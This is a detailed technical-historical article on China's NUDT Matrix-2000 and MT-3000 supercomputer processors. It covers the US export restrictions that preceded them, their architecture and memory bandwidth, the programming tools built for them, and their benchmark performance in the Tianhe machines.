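# The Matrix-2000 and MT-3000: NUDT's processors for the Tianhe supercomputers

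## Why did a Chinese military university design its own accelerators?

The Matrix-2000 and the MT-3000 are supercomputer processors that China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designed for its Tianhe ("Milky Way") machines. The Matrix-2000 is an accelerator, a chip that does the heavy arithmetic for a general-purpose processor beside it. In 2017 NUDT began using it to replace accelerators from the American company Intel in Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou, and the upgraded machine is called Tianhe-2A. The later MT-3000 combines the general-purpose processor and the accelerator on one chip. It is used in Tianhe-3, an exascale machine, one that can do 10^18 calculations per second. *A Self-Designed Heterogeneous Accelerator for Exascale High Performance Computing* (2021) describes an exascale NUDT chip of this combined kind.

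NUDT dates from 1953 and answers to both the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of National Defense, according to Tsay (2013), in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, an analysis from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. It researches weapons and military equipment, and it also built many of China's landmark supercomputers. Its Yinhe-1 of 1983, the country's first supercomputer, performed 100 million calculations per second. NUDT then built the first Chinese machines to reach a billion calculations per second (1992), a trillion (2000) and, with Tianhe-1, a quadrillion (2009), according to a talk by Yutong Lu, an NUDT professor and a designer of the Tianhe machines (Lu (2015), in *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application*).

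### Accelerators and the measurement of speed

An ordinary processor, or CPU, uses much of its silicon to run a single sequence of instructions quickly. It predicts which way a program will branch, reorders instructions and keeps large stores of recent data close by. A simulation of the weather or an aircraft wing needs less of this because it applies the same arithmetic to millions of grid cells. An accelerator therefore uses its silicon for many simpler cores and for vector units that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. The "host" CPU runs the operating system and the irregular parts of the program. It copies data to the accelerator, starts a routine there and collects the results. The copying takes time, and programmers have to split their code between two kinds of chip. However, these hybrid machines do more computation per transistor and per joule, as Lu argued in their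 favor. Energy efficiency is important for a machine like Tianhe-2, which drew 17.8 megawatts.

Scientific programs mostly use FP64, or double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. This gives about 16 decimal digits, which long simulations need because rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. Many chips work at least twice as fast on 32-bit numbers, so a speed figure should state its precision. The speeds below are in FP64 unless marked otherwise. A teraflops is 10^12 floating-point operations per second, and a petaflops is 10^15.

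A processor's peak performance is its number of cores times the operations each core can do per clock cycle times the clock speed. Each Intel Xeon CPU in Tianhe-2 had 12 cores doing 8 operations per cycle at 2.2 gigahertz, for a peak of 211 gigaflops (billions of operations per second). No program keeps every unit busy in every cycle, so the TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, uses a measured score from the LINPACK benchmark. LINPACK solves a system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, which takes roughly (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. The ratio of score to peak is the machine's LINPACK efficiency. High efficiency is easier to reach on LINPACK because it does a great deal of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, and Tsay warned that it would be hard for real scientific programs to match Tianhe-2's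 score.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres. The names no longer correspond closely to any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. The process nodes available at domestic factories therefore limit how well a domestically made accelerator can perform, however good its design.

### Foreign chips in the Tianhe machines

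In 2009, Tianhe-1 paired Intel CPUs with graphics processors (GPUs) from AMD, another American company. GPUs are designed for drawing images, but their many parallel units also suit scientific arithmetic. A year later, NUDT switched to Nvidia GPUs for Tianhe-1A. According to Lu, that machine had 7,168 nodes, each with its own processors and memory. NUDT's paper *The TianHe-1A Supercomputer* gives a peak of 4.7 petaflops and a LINPACK result of 2.57, an efficiency of 55%. The LINPACK result put Tianhe-1A first on the TOP500 in November 2010.

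Tianhe-2 followed in 2013, and nearly all its processors were Intel's. TOP500's *Highlights* (2013) lists 16,000 nodes, each with two Xeon CPUs and three Xeon Phis, Intel's accelerators at the time. Its peak performance was 54.9 petaflops, and it scored 33.86 petaflops on LINPACK, or 62% of peak. It led the TOP500 list from June 2013 to November 2015.

Each node had three Xeon Phis, not four as some press accounts say. Lu counted 48,000 Xeon Phis in the machine, which had 16,000 nodes, and Intel's *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org* also gives just over 48,000. TOP500's total of 3,120,000 cores comes to 195 per node. Subtracting 24 for the two Xeons leaves 171, which is three chips of 57 cores and is not divisible by four. At about 1 teraflops each, four Xeon Phis per node would have raised the machine's peak performance to about 71 petaflops, above its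 actual peak.

By the same calculation, the Xeon Phis supplied about 88% of Tianhe-2's peak performance and the Xeons supplied the rest. NUDT contributed the network that joined the nodes, the Kylin operating system, and the 4,096 FT-1500 processors in the front-end system, through which users submit their jobs. Chinese reports in 2010 had suggested that the FT-1500 would power the whole machine. Tsay concluded from its absence in the compute nodes that Chinese processors were not yet powerful enough to put a system among the world's fastest.

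### The licence refusal and the Entity List

NUDT planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 to about 100 petaflops. The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-end computing, reported in July 2015 that the plan had been to add another 45 petaflops by installing Knights Landing, Intel's next generation of Xeon Phi. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, gave the same account. An earlier TOP500 item, *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), reported instead that the machine would double in size, to 110 petaflops, using the same Intel parts it already had. The Knights Landing account is more likely, because doubling the number of old chips would have roughly doubled the electricity needed, and NUDT's published target for the upgraded machine was about 18 megawatts, hardly more than before.

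Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades* reports that Intel had told the US authorities about its part in the project. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it would need an export licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for specific supercomputer projects with Inspur, the Chinese firm that built Tianhe-2 with NUDT. The government rejected Intel's application. The public learned of this only in April 2015, when an Intel spokesperson confirmed it to The Register (2015) without saying when the refusal came.

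On 18 February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control arm, published *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). It added NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the list of organisations to which exporters may send controlled goods only under licence. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides on additions by majority vote.

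The Bureau's stated reason was that NUDT had used American processors and boards to produce Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It published no evidence for this belief, and the regulation did not require proof. The committee needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The suspicion was plausible. As Tsay had pointed out in 2013, the United States runs simulations in place of nuclear tests, and a Chinese state programme for supercomputer software had listed fusion and fission simulation among its fields. But the same programme covered drug research and animation, and the announced uses of Tianhe-2 were civilian, such as climate modelling. There is no public record of what the machines did for weapons designers, if anything.

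People often describe the measure as a ban on selling fast chips to China. WikiChip's *Matrix-2000*, a reference page on the processor, does so. The actual rule was both broader and narrower. It was broader because it required a licence for every item subject to the US Export Administration Regulations, a category that takes in ordinary American goods as well as fast processors, and because it applied whether one of the four organisations was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. Exporters could use none of the usual exceptions. It was narrower because it named four organisations and left other Chinese customers alone. Nor did it flatly prohibit anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to review applications for the four case by case, while it set a presumption of denial for the Pakistani and Emirati names in the same notice. Given that the government had already refused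 Intel, NUDT can have had little hope of a licence for the upgrade. (A presumption of denial now applies to NUDT as well, and in 2021 the department listed seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations.)

The rule applied to new deliveries. Goods already on their way on 18 February could go through if they had not needed a licence before. The notice did not require Guangzhou to give up or switch off the 80,000 Intel chips it already had, and Tianhe-2 continued to lead the TOP500 for the rest of the year. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, kept the Xeons. HPCwire (2017), drawing on a report by Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee who helps compile the TOP500, gave their number as 35,584, all of the same generation as the original 32,000. It is unclear where the additional 3,584 came from. They may have been spares, earlier deliveries or purchases through a third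 party.

### Did the ban create the Matrix-2000?

Journalists writing in 2017 mostly attributed the Matrix-2000 to the US embargo. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) says the chip "came into being" because the US government had stopped shipments of the Xeon Phi. Feldman called it "plan B". Dongarra, as quoted by HPCwire, counted about two years from the embargo to the replacement and was impressed by how quickly it was developed.

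Two years is very little time to develop a large processor and its software from scratch, but NUDT had long made digital signal processors (DSPs), chips that run the same few arithmetic steps over a stream of data, such as a radar echo, on little power. *An introduction to CPU and DSP design in China* (Hu, Zhang and Fu, 2015), a survey of the Chinese industry, traces NUDT's YHFT family of processors to the five-year plan of 2001–2005, when China began to develop its own CPUs and DSPs, mainly with support from a state research programme. One member of the family, described in *Design and Chip Implementation of a Heterogeneous Multi-core DSP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues), put a CPU core and four DSP cores on a single chip. Another had four cores called "FT-Matrix", a name partly reused for the Matrix-2000. *FT-Matrix* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the finished chip was made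 on a 65-nanometre process and ran at 500 megahertz.

That chip was far less capable than a supercomputer accelerator. Hu and colleagues put its peak at 32 billion multiply-and-add steps per second in 32-bit arithmetic, or 64 gigaflops. The accelerator that NUDT announced in 2015 was meant to be 75 times as fast at the same precision and to handle FP64 as well. Experience with signal processors shows that the university had the engineers to design an accelerator, but not that they were planning to replace Intel.

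A patent application comes closer to showing that. On 9 April 2014, four months before Intel heard from the Commerce Department, the Chinese patent office published *Universal computing digital signal processor* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2014). It describes a single chip with CPU cores for the operating system and DSP cores for 64-bit arithmetic, intended to support general scientific calculation while keeping the low power consumption of a DSP. So NUDT was thinking about DSPs for scientific computing before the ban. The layout looks more like the MT-3000 of several years later than the Matrix-2000, which needs a separate host.

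According to a Xinhua report dated 9 July 2014, also before the notice to Intel, Tianhe-2 would begin a hardware upgrade in 2015 and then run entirely on domestic chips (Beijing Review, 2014). This is the best single piece of evidence that a Chinese replacement was already scheduled, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Xinhua named no chip, and people had made the same promise for the FT-1500 in 2010, with little result. In the same report, the centre's director, Yuan Xuefeng, expected more than 100 petaflops by early September 2014, but Tianhe-2's LINPACK score did not change that year or the next. The report is also hard to reconcile with the Knights Landing plan, unless NUDT intended to use Intel's new parts first and its own afterwards, or had not yet chosen between them.

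In July 2015, five months after the listing, Lu presented the specification of the "Matrix2000 GPDSP" (general-purpose DSP) at a conference in Frankfurt. The chip was to deliver about 2.4 teraflops at around 200 watts. Since NUDT proposed to have the chips running within a year or so, The Next Platform reasoned that it must already have developed and tested them. But NUDT did not install them until 2017. They had the promised speed but used ordinary server memory instead of the faster type Lu had promised, and The Next Platform doubted that their cores were DSP cores at all. If NUDT changed the core design after 2015, its earlier signal processors are weaker evidence of the delivered chip's origin, and Dongarra's figure of two years seems closer to the truth for that design.

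According to WikiChip, NUDT was already planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban and sped up its development afterwards. The earlier planning is well supported, at least for a Chinese accelerator of some sort. The speedup is plausible, but the known dates don't show it. Xinhua's report in 2014 pointed to domestic chips from 2015, Lu's team in 2015 hoped for 2016, and the installation was only about a quarter complete in September 2017. Nobody outside NUDT has seen a schedule from before the ban to compare these dates with.

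The ban's most likely effect was to make NUDT depend more on its own accelerator. In 2013 NUDT had its own processor but used Intel's in Tianhe-2's compute nodes, because they were better and Intel would sell them. Without the ban, it could have kept its new accelerator out of the compute nodes for another generation too. But it had no licence for Knights Landing and so no American part to fall back on, and it needed more than 35,000 accelerators for Guangzhou.

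## How does the Matrix-2000 work, and did it make up for the Xeon Phi?

The Matrix-2000 has 128 simple cores, in four groups of 32 that NUDT calls supernodes. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from NUDT's presentations at a conference in Guangzhou in September 2017, which were the source of the Dongarra report that HPCwire quoted. *MOCL* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a paper by NUDT's own programmers, added some details by describing a compiler they had written for the chip.

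### From one core to the whole machine

Each core is a RISC (reduced instruction set computer) design, with a small set of simple instructions that it runs in program order. A Xeon core reorders instructions to keep busy while it waits for data. A Matrix-2000 core mostly waits, but omitting the reordering hardware saves silicon and power. Each core has two vector units for heavy arithmetic. Each unit is 256 bits wide, enough for four FP64 numbers, and can multiply and add in one step, which counts as two operations. That gives each core 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 operations per cycle, or 19.2 gigaflops at the chip's 1.2 gigahertz.

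Four cores form a cluster and share a cache, a small store of recently used data. A supernode has eight clusters, connected by a 4 by 2 grid of routers, and two memory controllers. Hardware in the supernode keeps the cached copies consistent, so a core never works with a number that another core has since changed.

That protection applies only within a supernode. According to WikiChip, a direct link of 25.6 gigabytes per second joins each supernode to each of the other three, with a round trip of about 20 nanoseconds. Programs have to copy data across these links explicitly, so the chip behaves more like four 32-core computers in one package than one 128-core computer. The chip runs its own lightweight version of Linux and exchanges data with the host Xeons over a PCI Express 3.0 connection.

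The chip's peak performance is 4 supernodes × 32 cores × 16 operations per cycle × 1.2 gigahertz = 2.4576 teraflops. Its peak power is about 240 watts, which gives about 10 gigaflops per watt. Peak performance doubles for 32-bit numbers, but the chip has no 16-bit arithmetic.

Tianhe-2A has 17,792 nodes, each with two Xeons and two Matrix-2000s, so it has 35,584 of each. The accelerators contribute 35,584 × 2.4576 teraflops, or 87.45 petaflops. The twelve-core Xeons contribute 35,584 × 0.2112 teraflops, or 7.52 petaflops. The total is the 94.97 petaflops that NUDT announced, and the Matrix-2000s provide 92% of it.

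### Too little memory bandwidth

The chip has eight channels of DDR4-2400, ordinary server memory. Each channel delivers 8 bytes 2.4 billion times a second, so together they deliver 153.6 gigabytes per second. At peak performance, that is 0.0625 bytes per operation. An FP64 number is 8 bytes, so the cores have to do 128 operations on every number they fetch to stay fully busy.

The measured ratio is worse. insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017) gives 96 gigabytes per second on STREAM, a standard test of memory speed, against 2.2 teraflops of achieved arithmetic. That is 23 operations per byte, or about 180 per number. (The same measurement settles a small disagreement about the hardware. The Next Platform counted only four memory channels, but four could not have delivered more than 76.8 gigabytes per second.)

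Multiplying two large matrices suits such a chip. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, it takes about 2*n*³ operations on 3*n*² numbers. At *n* = 1,000, that is about 670 operations for each number, provided that the program reuses data while it is still in the cache. LINPACK is similar. By contrast, a program might multiply one long list of numbers by a constant and add the result to another list. For every two operations, it reads two numbers and writes one, moving 24 bytes. At 96 gigabytes per second, the chip can do this at 8 gigaflops, a third of one percent of its peak. Many fluid and weather simulations are closer to this second case because they do only a little arithmetic to update each grid cell.

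### A signal processor or a RISC chip?

The delivered chip differs somewhat from the one Lu presented in Frankfurt in July 2015. The Next Platform reported at the time that the cores of her "Matrix2000 GPDSP" had their own vector memory and used VLIW (very long instruction word) instructions, in which the compiler packs several operations into one instruction to run together. The delivered chip has RISC cores, and Zhang and colleagues state that it has no separate on-chip memory of the kind GPU programs use. Feldman was still calling the chip a GPDSP in September 2017.

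NUDT did build a signal processor much like the one Lu described, so the "DSP" label is unlikely to have been a ruse, although The Next Platform suggested in 2017 that it might have been. The Next Platform also reported a rumor that the Matrix-2000's cores were based on ARM, the processor family found in most phones. The rumor came from Satoshi Matsuoka, a Japanese supercomputer designer who had attended the conference, and it may be right.

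It appears in NUDT's papers as "Matrix2". *Efficient Large-scale 1D FFT Vectorization on Multi-core Vector Accelerator*, a 2019 conference paper by Liu, Tian and colleagues, calls it a multi-core vector processor "developed by us". It is a VLIW design, with a scalar unit that controls program flow, a vector unit for arithmetic, and a vector memory that programs fill by explicit transfers. Liu, Tian and colleagues ran their code on the chip when the Matrix-2000 had already been in use in Guangzhou for at least a year. The two must be different chips, because in another test a single Matrix2 core multiplied FP64 matrices at 94 gigaflops, almost five times the peak of a Matrix-2000 core.

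Several documents link Matrix2 to the GPDSP of 2015. National University of Defense Technology's *Method for achieving large-scale high-performance Linpack testing benchmark for GPDSP* (2015), a patent document published two months before Lu's talk, covers a chip with CPU cores, DSP cores and on-chip vector memory. A GPDSP memory patent that Chen and colleagues published in June 2015 names a Liu Zhong, presumably the lead author of the Matrix2 paper, as an inventor. In *Advancing DSP into HPC, AI, and beyond*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) treat "FT-Matrix2" as the successor to NUDT's FT-Matrix signal processor.

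So there were two designs, and NUDT most likely announced one for Tianhe-2A and installed the other. Dongarra's remark that most of Lu's 2015 slide "has been realized" is true of the speed and the division into supernodes, but not of the cores or the memory. Why NUDT switched is unclear, but one plausible reason is that programs written for Tianhe-2's Xeon Phis would have been easier to move to a RISC chip than to a VLIW signal processor. Those Xeon Phis, from the Knights Corner generation, also had many simple in-order cores with wide vector units and ran Linux. NUDT kept developing the signal processors and returned to VLIW for the MT-3000.

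### Turning GPU-style programs into loops

Zhang and colleagues wanted the Matrix-2000 to run programs in OpenCL, a standard language for accelerators. An OpenCL programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, to run once for each piece of data. Each run is called a work-item and belongs to a work-group, whose members can share data and wait for one another.

The MOCL compiler wraps the kernel in a loop, so that one thread runs all the work-items of a group in turn, whereas a GPU runs many of them side by side. A group of 256 work-items becomes a loop with 256 iterations, and the 32 cores of a supernode can process 32 groups at the same time.

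The difficulty is the barrier, a point in the kernel that every work-item in a group must reach before any of them may continue. Suppose each work-item writes a result before the barrier and reads its neighbor's result after it. A single loop would run the first work-item to the end before its neighbor had started, so it would read a result that did not exist yet. MOCL therefore splits the kernel at the barrier into two loops. The first runs every work-item up to the barrier, and the second runs them from there, using an array to keep the values each work-item still needs after the barrier.

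Running a group in sequence also prevents two of its work-items from updating a shared counter at the same time, so MOCL can replace the slow, protected form of such an update with ordinary addition. This made one program, which counts how often values occur, 4.32 times as fast.

The team tested MOCL on 70 benchmark programs, comparing 32 threads on one supernode with a single thread. The average speedup was 7.1, against an ideal of 32. One program, EP, reached 31.7, with 4,096 work-groups to spread over the threads and a kernel that ran for 11 seconds at a time. Others had only one or two work-groups, which left nearly all the cores idle. A few ran more slowly on 32 threads than on one because they called their kernels more than 1,400 times for about 100 microseconds each, and managing the threads took longer than the work.

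Some GPU programming habits slowed programs down on the Matrix-2000. GPU programs often copy data into fast "local" memory before using it, but the Matrix-2000's local memory is part of main memory, so the copying wastes time. Removing it from four programs made them 1.3 times as fast on average and up to 2.4 times. The order in which a program reads data could affect speed far more. One matrix multiplication ran 17.74 times as fast when each work-item read adjacent addresses instead of scattered ones, which is consistent with the chip's shortage of bandwidth.

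All these speedups compare the Matrix-2000 with itself. Zhang and colleagues did not run the programs on a Xeon Phi, so their results show that the chip was usable and how much rewriting programs might need, but not whether Guangzhou's users were better off. Their test across several chips also gave mixed results. The running time of a fixed-size fluid simulation hardly fell beyond eight supernodes, the number in one node. When they enlarged the problem along with the hardware, the time rose only slowly.

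### Was it a good replacement?

The Matrix-2000 made up for the Xeon Phi on LINPACK, but well after the 2016 date that Lu's team had hoped for. Dongarra expected the full machine by November 2017, but its new score didn't appear on the TOP500 list until June 2018.

| | Tianhe-2 | Tianhe-2A |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,000 | 17,792 |
| Accelerators | 48,000 Xeon Phis | 35,584 Matrix-2000s |
| Peak per accelerator | 1.0 teraflops | 2.46 teraflops |
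| Peak on the TOP500 | 54.90 petaflops | 100.68 petaflops |
| LINPACK | 33.86 petaflops | 61.44 petaflops |
| LINPACK efficiency | 62% | 61% |
| Power | 17.8 megawatts | about 18 megawatts |
| LINPACK per watt | 1.9 gigaflops | 3.4 gigaflops |

TOP500 lists a peak 6% above the 94.97 petaflops announced in 2017, although the number of cores is the same. If the Xeons were unchanged, the Matrix-2000s would have had to run at about 1.28 gigahertz to reach that peak. NUDT may have raised the clock speed before the final test.

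The share of peak performance reached on LINPACK barely changed from Tianhe-2 to Tianhe-2A. An early run on 4,096 nodes reached 64% of peak, according to insideHPC, and the full machine reached slightly less. Energy efficiency improved much more, since Tianhe-2A did 1.8 times the work on almost the same electricity. The Next Platform reported a larger gain, from 1.9 to 5.3 gigaflops per watt, but the first figure uses LINPACK performance, as in TOP500 (2015), and the second uses peak performance. The Matrix-2000 itself used a fifth more power than its target of about 200 watts.

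The harder comparison is with Knights Landing, the chip NUDT had wanted. Dongarra judged the Matrix-2000 to be at "about the same level", while WikiChip calls it "not nearly as powerful". The Next Platform puts Knights Landing at about 3 teraflops. The Matrix-2000 falls short of that by a little under a fifth, so Dongarra's judgment is closer on arithmetic performance.

WikiChip has the better case on memory. The Matrix-2000 lacked the fast in-package memory of Knights Landing. Even the old Knights Corner used graphics memory with about twice the Matrix-2000's rated bandwidth, and the upgrade left Guangzhou with a quarter fewer accelerators. A program limited by memory speed could well have run more slowly on Tianhe-2A than on Tianhe-2, unless it was too large for the old cards, which held only 8 gigabytes each. Zhang and colleagues give 128 gigabytes for the two Matrix-2000s in a node. NUDT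 also made the network ports 40% faster and the file system twice as fast, and some programs will have gained more from those changes than from the new accelerators.

The delay made little difference to Tianhe-2A's place on the TOP500. Sunway TaihuLight, another Chinese machine, had taken first place in June 2016 with 93 petaflops, so Tianhe-2A would have come second if it had been on time, and the old Tianhe-2 already held second place until the end of 2017. When Tianhe-2A entered the list in June 2018, it came fourth because two new American machines, Summit and Sierra, were also ahead of it. It stayed in the top ten until June 2023 and had dropped to 31st by June 2025.

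## How does the MT-3000 work, and what do programs get out of it?

The MT-3000 puts a supercomputer node's CPU and accelerators on one chip. NUDT first built a Tianhe-3 prototype that kept them on separate chips, as in Tianhe-2A, but replaced Intel's Xeons with a Chinese CPU, Phytium's FT-2000+. The prototype's accelerator was the Matrix-2000+, an updated Matrix-2000.

The FT-2000+ has 64 Arm cores running at 2.3 gigahertz and a peak of 588.8 gigaflops, according to *Characterizing Scalability of Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplications on Phytium FT-2000+ Many-cores* (2019). That is about a quarter of a Matrix-2000's peak, and the chip uses at most 96 watts. The same study tested multiplication with 1,008 sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros and need little arithmetic for each number fetched. Four threads were on average only 1.93 times as fast as one. In a later analysis of Tianhe-3,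 The Next Platform describes the Matrix-2000+ as another chip of four supernodes but found no performance figures for it. The chip seems to have kept its predecessor's low memory bandwidth. When researchers trained image-recognition networks on the prototype, this held the accelerator back, while the CPU could get close to its peak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Prototype Tested with AI Workloads*.

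Putting the host and accelerators on one chip did not solve that problem, but it removed the link between them. The MT-3000's CPU cores can read and write the accelerators' memory directly.

### One instruction stream for 16 cores

Most of the public detail about the MT-3000 comes from the NUDT team that wrote its software. *Programming bare-metal accelerators with heterogeneous threading models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with two zones. The general-purpose zone has 16 CPU cores that run Linux at 2.0 gigahertz. The acceleration zone has four independent clusters that run at 1.2 gigahertz. The clusters are "bare-metal", meaning they have no operating system and programs must manage the hardware themselves.

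Each cluster contains 24 acceleration arrays, and each array has one control core and 16 accelerator cores. The control core handles a single stream of instructions, and all 16 accelerator cores carry out each instruction in the same cycle, on different data. This saves the chip area that 16 separate instruction decoders would need. The design suits a program that applies the same operations to every grid cell, but it wastes capacity when some cells need different operations.

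An accelerator core can start up to six operations per cycle, using three multiply-accumulate units, one integer unit and two units that load or store data. A multiply-accumulate, like the Matrix-2000's combined multiply and add, counts as two floating-point operations. The design is VLIW, as in NUDT's earlier signal processors, so the compiler is responsible for filling all six places in each instruction.

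Even the fastest memory cannot supply new numbers for all three multiply-accumulates. They need six factors per cycle, but the two load units can load at most four FP64 numbers. To run near peak, a program therefore has to keep some numbers in the core's registers and reuse them.

### Is the peak 11.6 or 12.87 teraflops?

The accelerator cores have a combined peak of 1,536 × 3 × 2 × 1.2 gigahertz = 11.06 teraflops. NUDT gives 11.6, and the difference probably comes from the other cores. *LifeTrain* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI training on the chip, lists two scalar multiply-accumulate units alongside the vector ones. If each of the 96 control cores has two such units and they handle FP64, they add 0.46 teraflops. The total would then be 11.52, which would explain why *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chip's peak as "up to 11.5". The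 16 CPU cores would add another 0.13 teraflops if they did as much per cycle as those of the FT-2000+, bringing the total to 11.65.

The 11.6 teraflops figure is almost certainly the chip's peak, though The Next Platform took it to be a LINPACK result and divided it by the chip's LINPACK efficiency of 90.12% to get a peak of 12.87. At 1.2 gigahertz, a peak of 12.87 teraflops needs about 10,700 operations per cycle, and all the units just counted supply about 9,700. NUDT also built a prototype from 1,024 MT-3000s. At 11.6 teraflops per chip, its peak would be 11.88 petaflops, which matches the "nearly 12" that NUDT gives. At 12.87 teraflops per chip, it would be 13.2 petaflops. *An efficient heterogeneous parallel algorithm of the 3D MOC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper partly from NUDT, also gives 11.6 as the peak.

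One chip therefore reaches about 10.5 teraflops on LINPACK. The 1,024-chip prototype reached 82.1% of its peak (NUDT rounds this to 80%), or about 9.75 petaflops. Tianhe-2A reaches only 61%, but it is a much larger machine, and efficiency usually falls with size.

NUDT also gives an energy efficiency of 45.4 gigaflops per watt. At 11.6 teraflops, that implies a power of about 256 watts, only slightly more than a Matrix-2000 uses for about a fifth of the arithmetic. It is unclear whether the 256 watts include the memory. The Next Platform assumed that they do not and guessed 300 watts for chip and memory together.

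### Five kinds of memory

In the acceleration zone, programs cannot rely on caches for their data and have to place it themselves, in five kinds of memory.

| Memory | Size | Which cores can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar memory | 64 KB per array | The array's control core |
| Array memory | 768 KB per array | The array's 16 accelerator cores |
| Global shared memory | 6 MB per cluster | All cores in the cluster, and the CPU cores |
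| High-bandwidth shared memory | 48 MB per cluster | All cores in the cluster, and the CPU cores |
| DDR4 (outside the chip) | 32 GB per cluster | All cores in the cluster, and the CPU cores |

An accelerator core cannot access another cluster's memory, so the CPU cores must manage transfers between clusters. Lu, Ma and colleagues measured these transfers at about 3.7 gigabytes per second, which is slow for two parts of the same chip.

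Each array memory can deliver 512 bytes per cycle, or 59 terabytes per second across the 96 arrays. Published figures for the DDR4 memory differ. The Next Platform gives 204 gigabytes per second for each of the four 32-gigabyte blocks. Two 2026 studies from Beihang University in Beijing, *LifeTrain* and *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues), put the usable bandwidth at about 30 gigabytes per second per cluster, or 120 for the chip.

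The 204 gigabytes per second is most likely the rated memory bandwidth of the whole chip. Eight channels of DDR4-3200 deliver 204.8 gigabytes per second. The chip would need 32 channels, far more than server processors of the time had, to give every cluster that much. If each cluster has two channels, the measured 30 gigabytes per second is 59% of its rated bandwidth, close to the 62% that the Matrix-2000 reached on STREAM.

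At 120 gigabytes per second, the MT-3000 must do about 97 operations per byte fetched to stay fully busy, or more than 770 per FP64 number. That ratio is almost four times the Matrix-2000's, because NUDT increased arithmetic speed by a factor of 4.7 but measured bandwidth by only 1.25. Multiplying a long list of numbers by a constant and adding it to another list would run at about 10 gigaflops, against 8 on the older chip. The large on-chip memories are meant to compensate, but they can do so only when a program reuses the same data many times.

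### Adding two lists with hthreads

NUDT wrote a programming interface called hthreads to make the bare hardware easier to program. Fang and colleagues illustrate it with a program that adds two lists and stores the result in a third.

The first half runs on a CPU core. It opens one cluster as a device, loads the compiled kernel and reserves space in that cluster's DDR4 for the three lists. Then it creates a group of threads and waits for them to finish. Each thread occupies one acceleration array until it exits, so a cluster runs at most 24 threads at once.

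The second half runs on the arrays. Each thread looks up its thread number to find its share of the lists and reserves three buffers in its array memory, each with room for 16,384 numbers. It copies a piece of A and a piece of B from DDR4 into two of the buffers, adds them 16 numbers at a time, and copies the sums back to C. Then it moves to the next piece. Hardware called a direct memory access (DMA) engine copies the data in blocks without occupying the cores.

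Each buffer takes 128 kilobytes, so every round moves 384 kilobytes in or out. If 24 arrays share 30 gigabytes per second, that takes about 315 microseconds, while the additions take one or two. The arrays are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. A more careful program could fetch the next piece while it adds the current one, but that would save at most one or two microseconds per round.

Starting a kernel also takes time. With NUDT's lower-level library, the CPU had to start the control cores one at a time and then check a flag for each to see whether it had finished, which took 700 microseconds for 24 cores. hthreads leaves a small program running on the cores between kernels. A hardware signal called an interrupt wakes them for the next kernel, and one core can gather the others' completion signals and report to the CPU. Fang and colleagues report that this cut the overhead to 400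 microseconds. A cluster at peak could multiply two 830 by 830 matrices in that time, so they advise programmers to make each kernel run for much longer than its launch. On the MT-3000, some of the OpenCL programs that NUDT had tested on the Matrix-2000 would spend most of their time on launches, because they make more than a thousand kernel calls of about 100 microseconds each.

Matrix multiplication benefits much more from on-chip memory than list addition does. Fang and colleagues cut the matrices into tiles, copied the tiles into scalar or array memory and reused them there. Their four versions ran 9.4, 16, 33 and 392 times as fast as a simple parallel program.

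The 392-fold gain is a poor guide to how good the final program was. A simple program that leaves its matrices in DDR4 repeatedly fetches the same numbers over the slowest connection, because there is no large cache to hold them. It may not have used the accelerator cores at all, since programmers have to call on them through special vector types. Fang and colleagues give neither the speed in teraflops nor the share of peak, so the final program could still have left much of the chip idle. The Beihang inference team reports more informative figures for its own matrix multiplication, which reached 63% of peak in 32-bit arithmetic and 70% in 16-bit on one cluster, although this took hand-written assembly code.

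Programmers who prefer OpenCL can use MOCL3, the successor to NUDT's compiler for the Matrix-2000. MOCL3 places OpenCL's "local" memory in the scalar or array memory, and using local memory made matrix multiplications about 2.8 times as fast on average. On the Matrix-2000, copying data into local memory only wasted time. Programs written for GPUs should therefore suit the MT-3000 somewhat better than they did the Matrix-2000.

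### Scientific programs

Li and colleagues simulated how neutrons travel through a reactor core by following large numbers of straight tracks across a grid. The main part of their program reached 23.6% of peak on one cluster, much less than LINPACK's 90% on a single chip but far more than the list addition. They describe 23.6% as close to the theoretical limit. If so, this method can't use about three-quarters of the cluster's arithmetic capacity, however well it is programmed.

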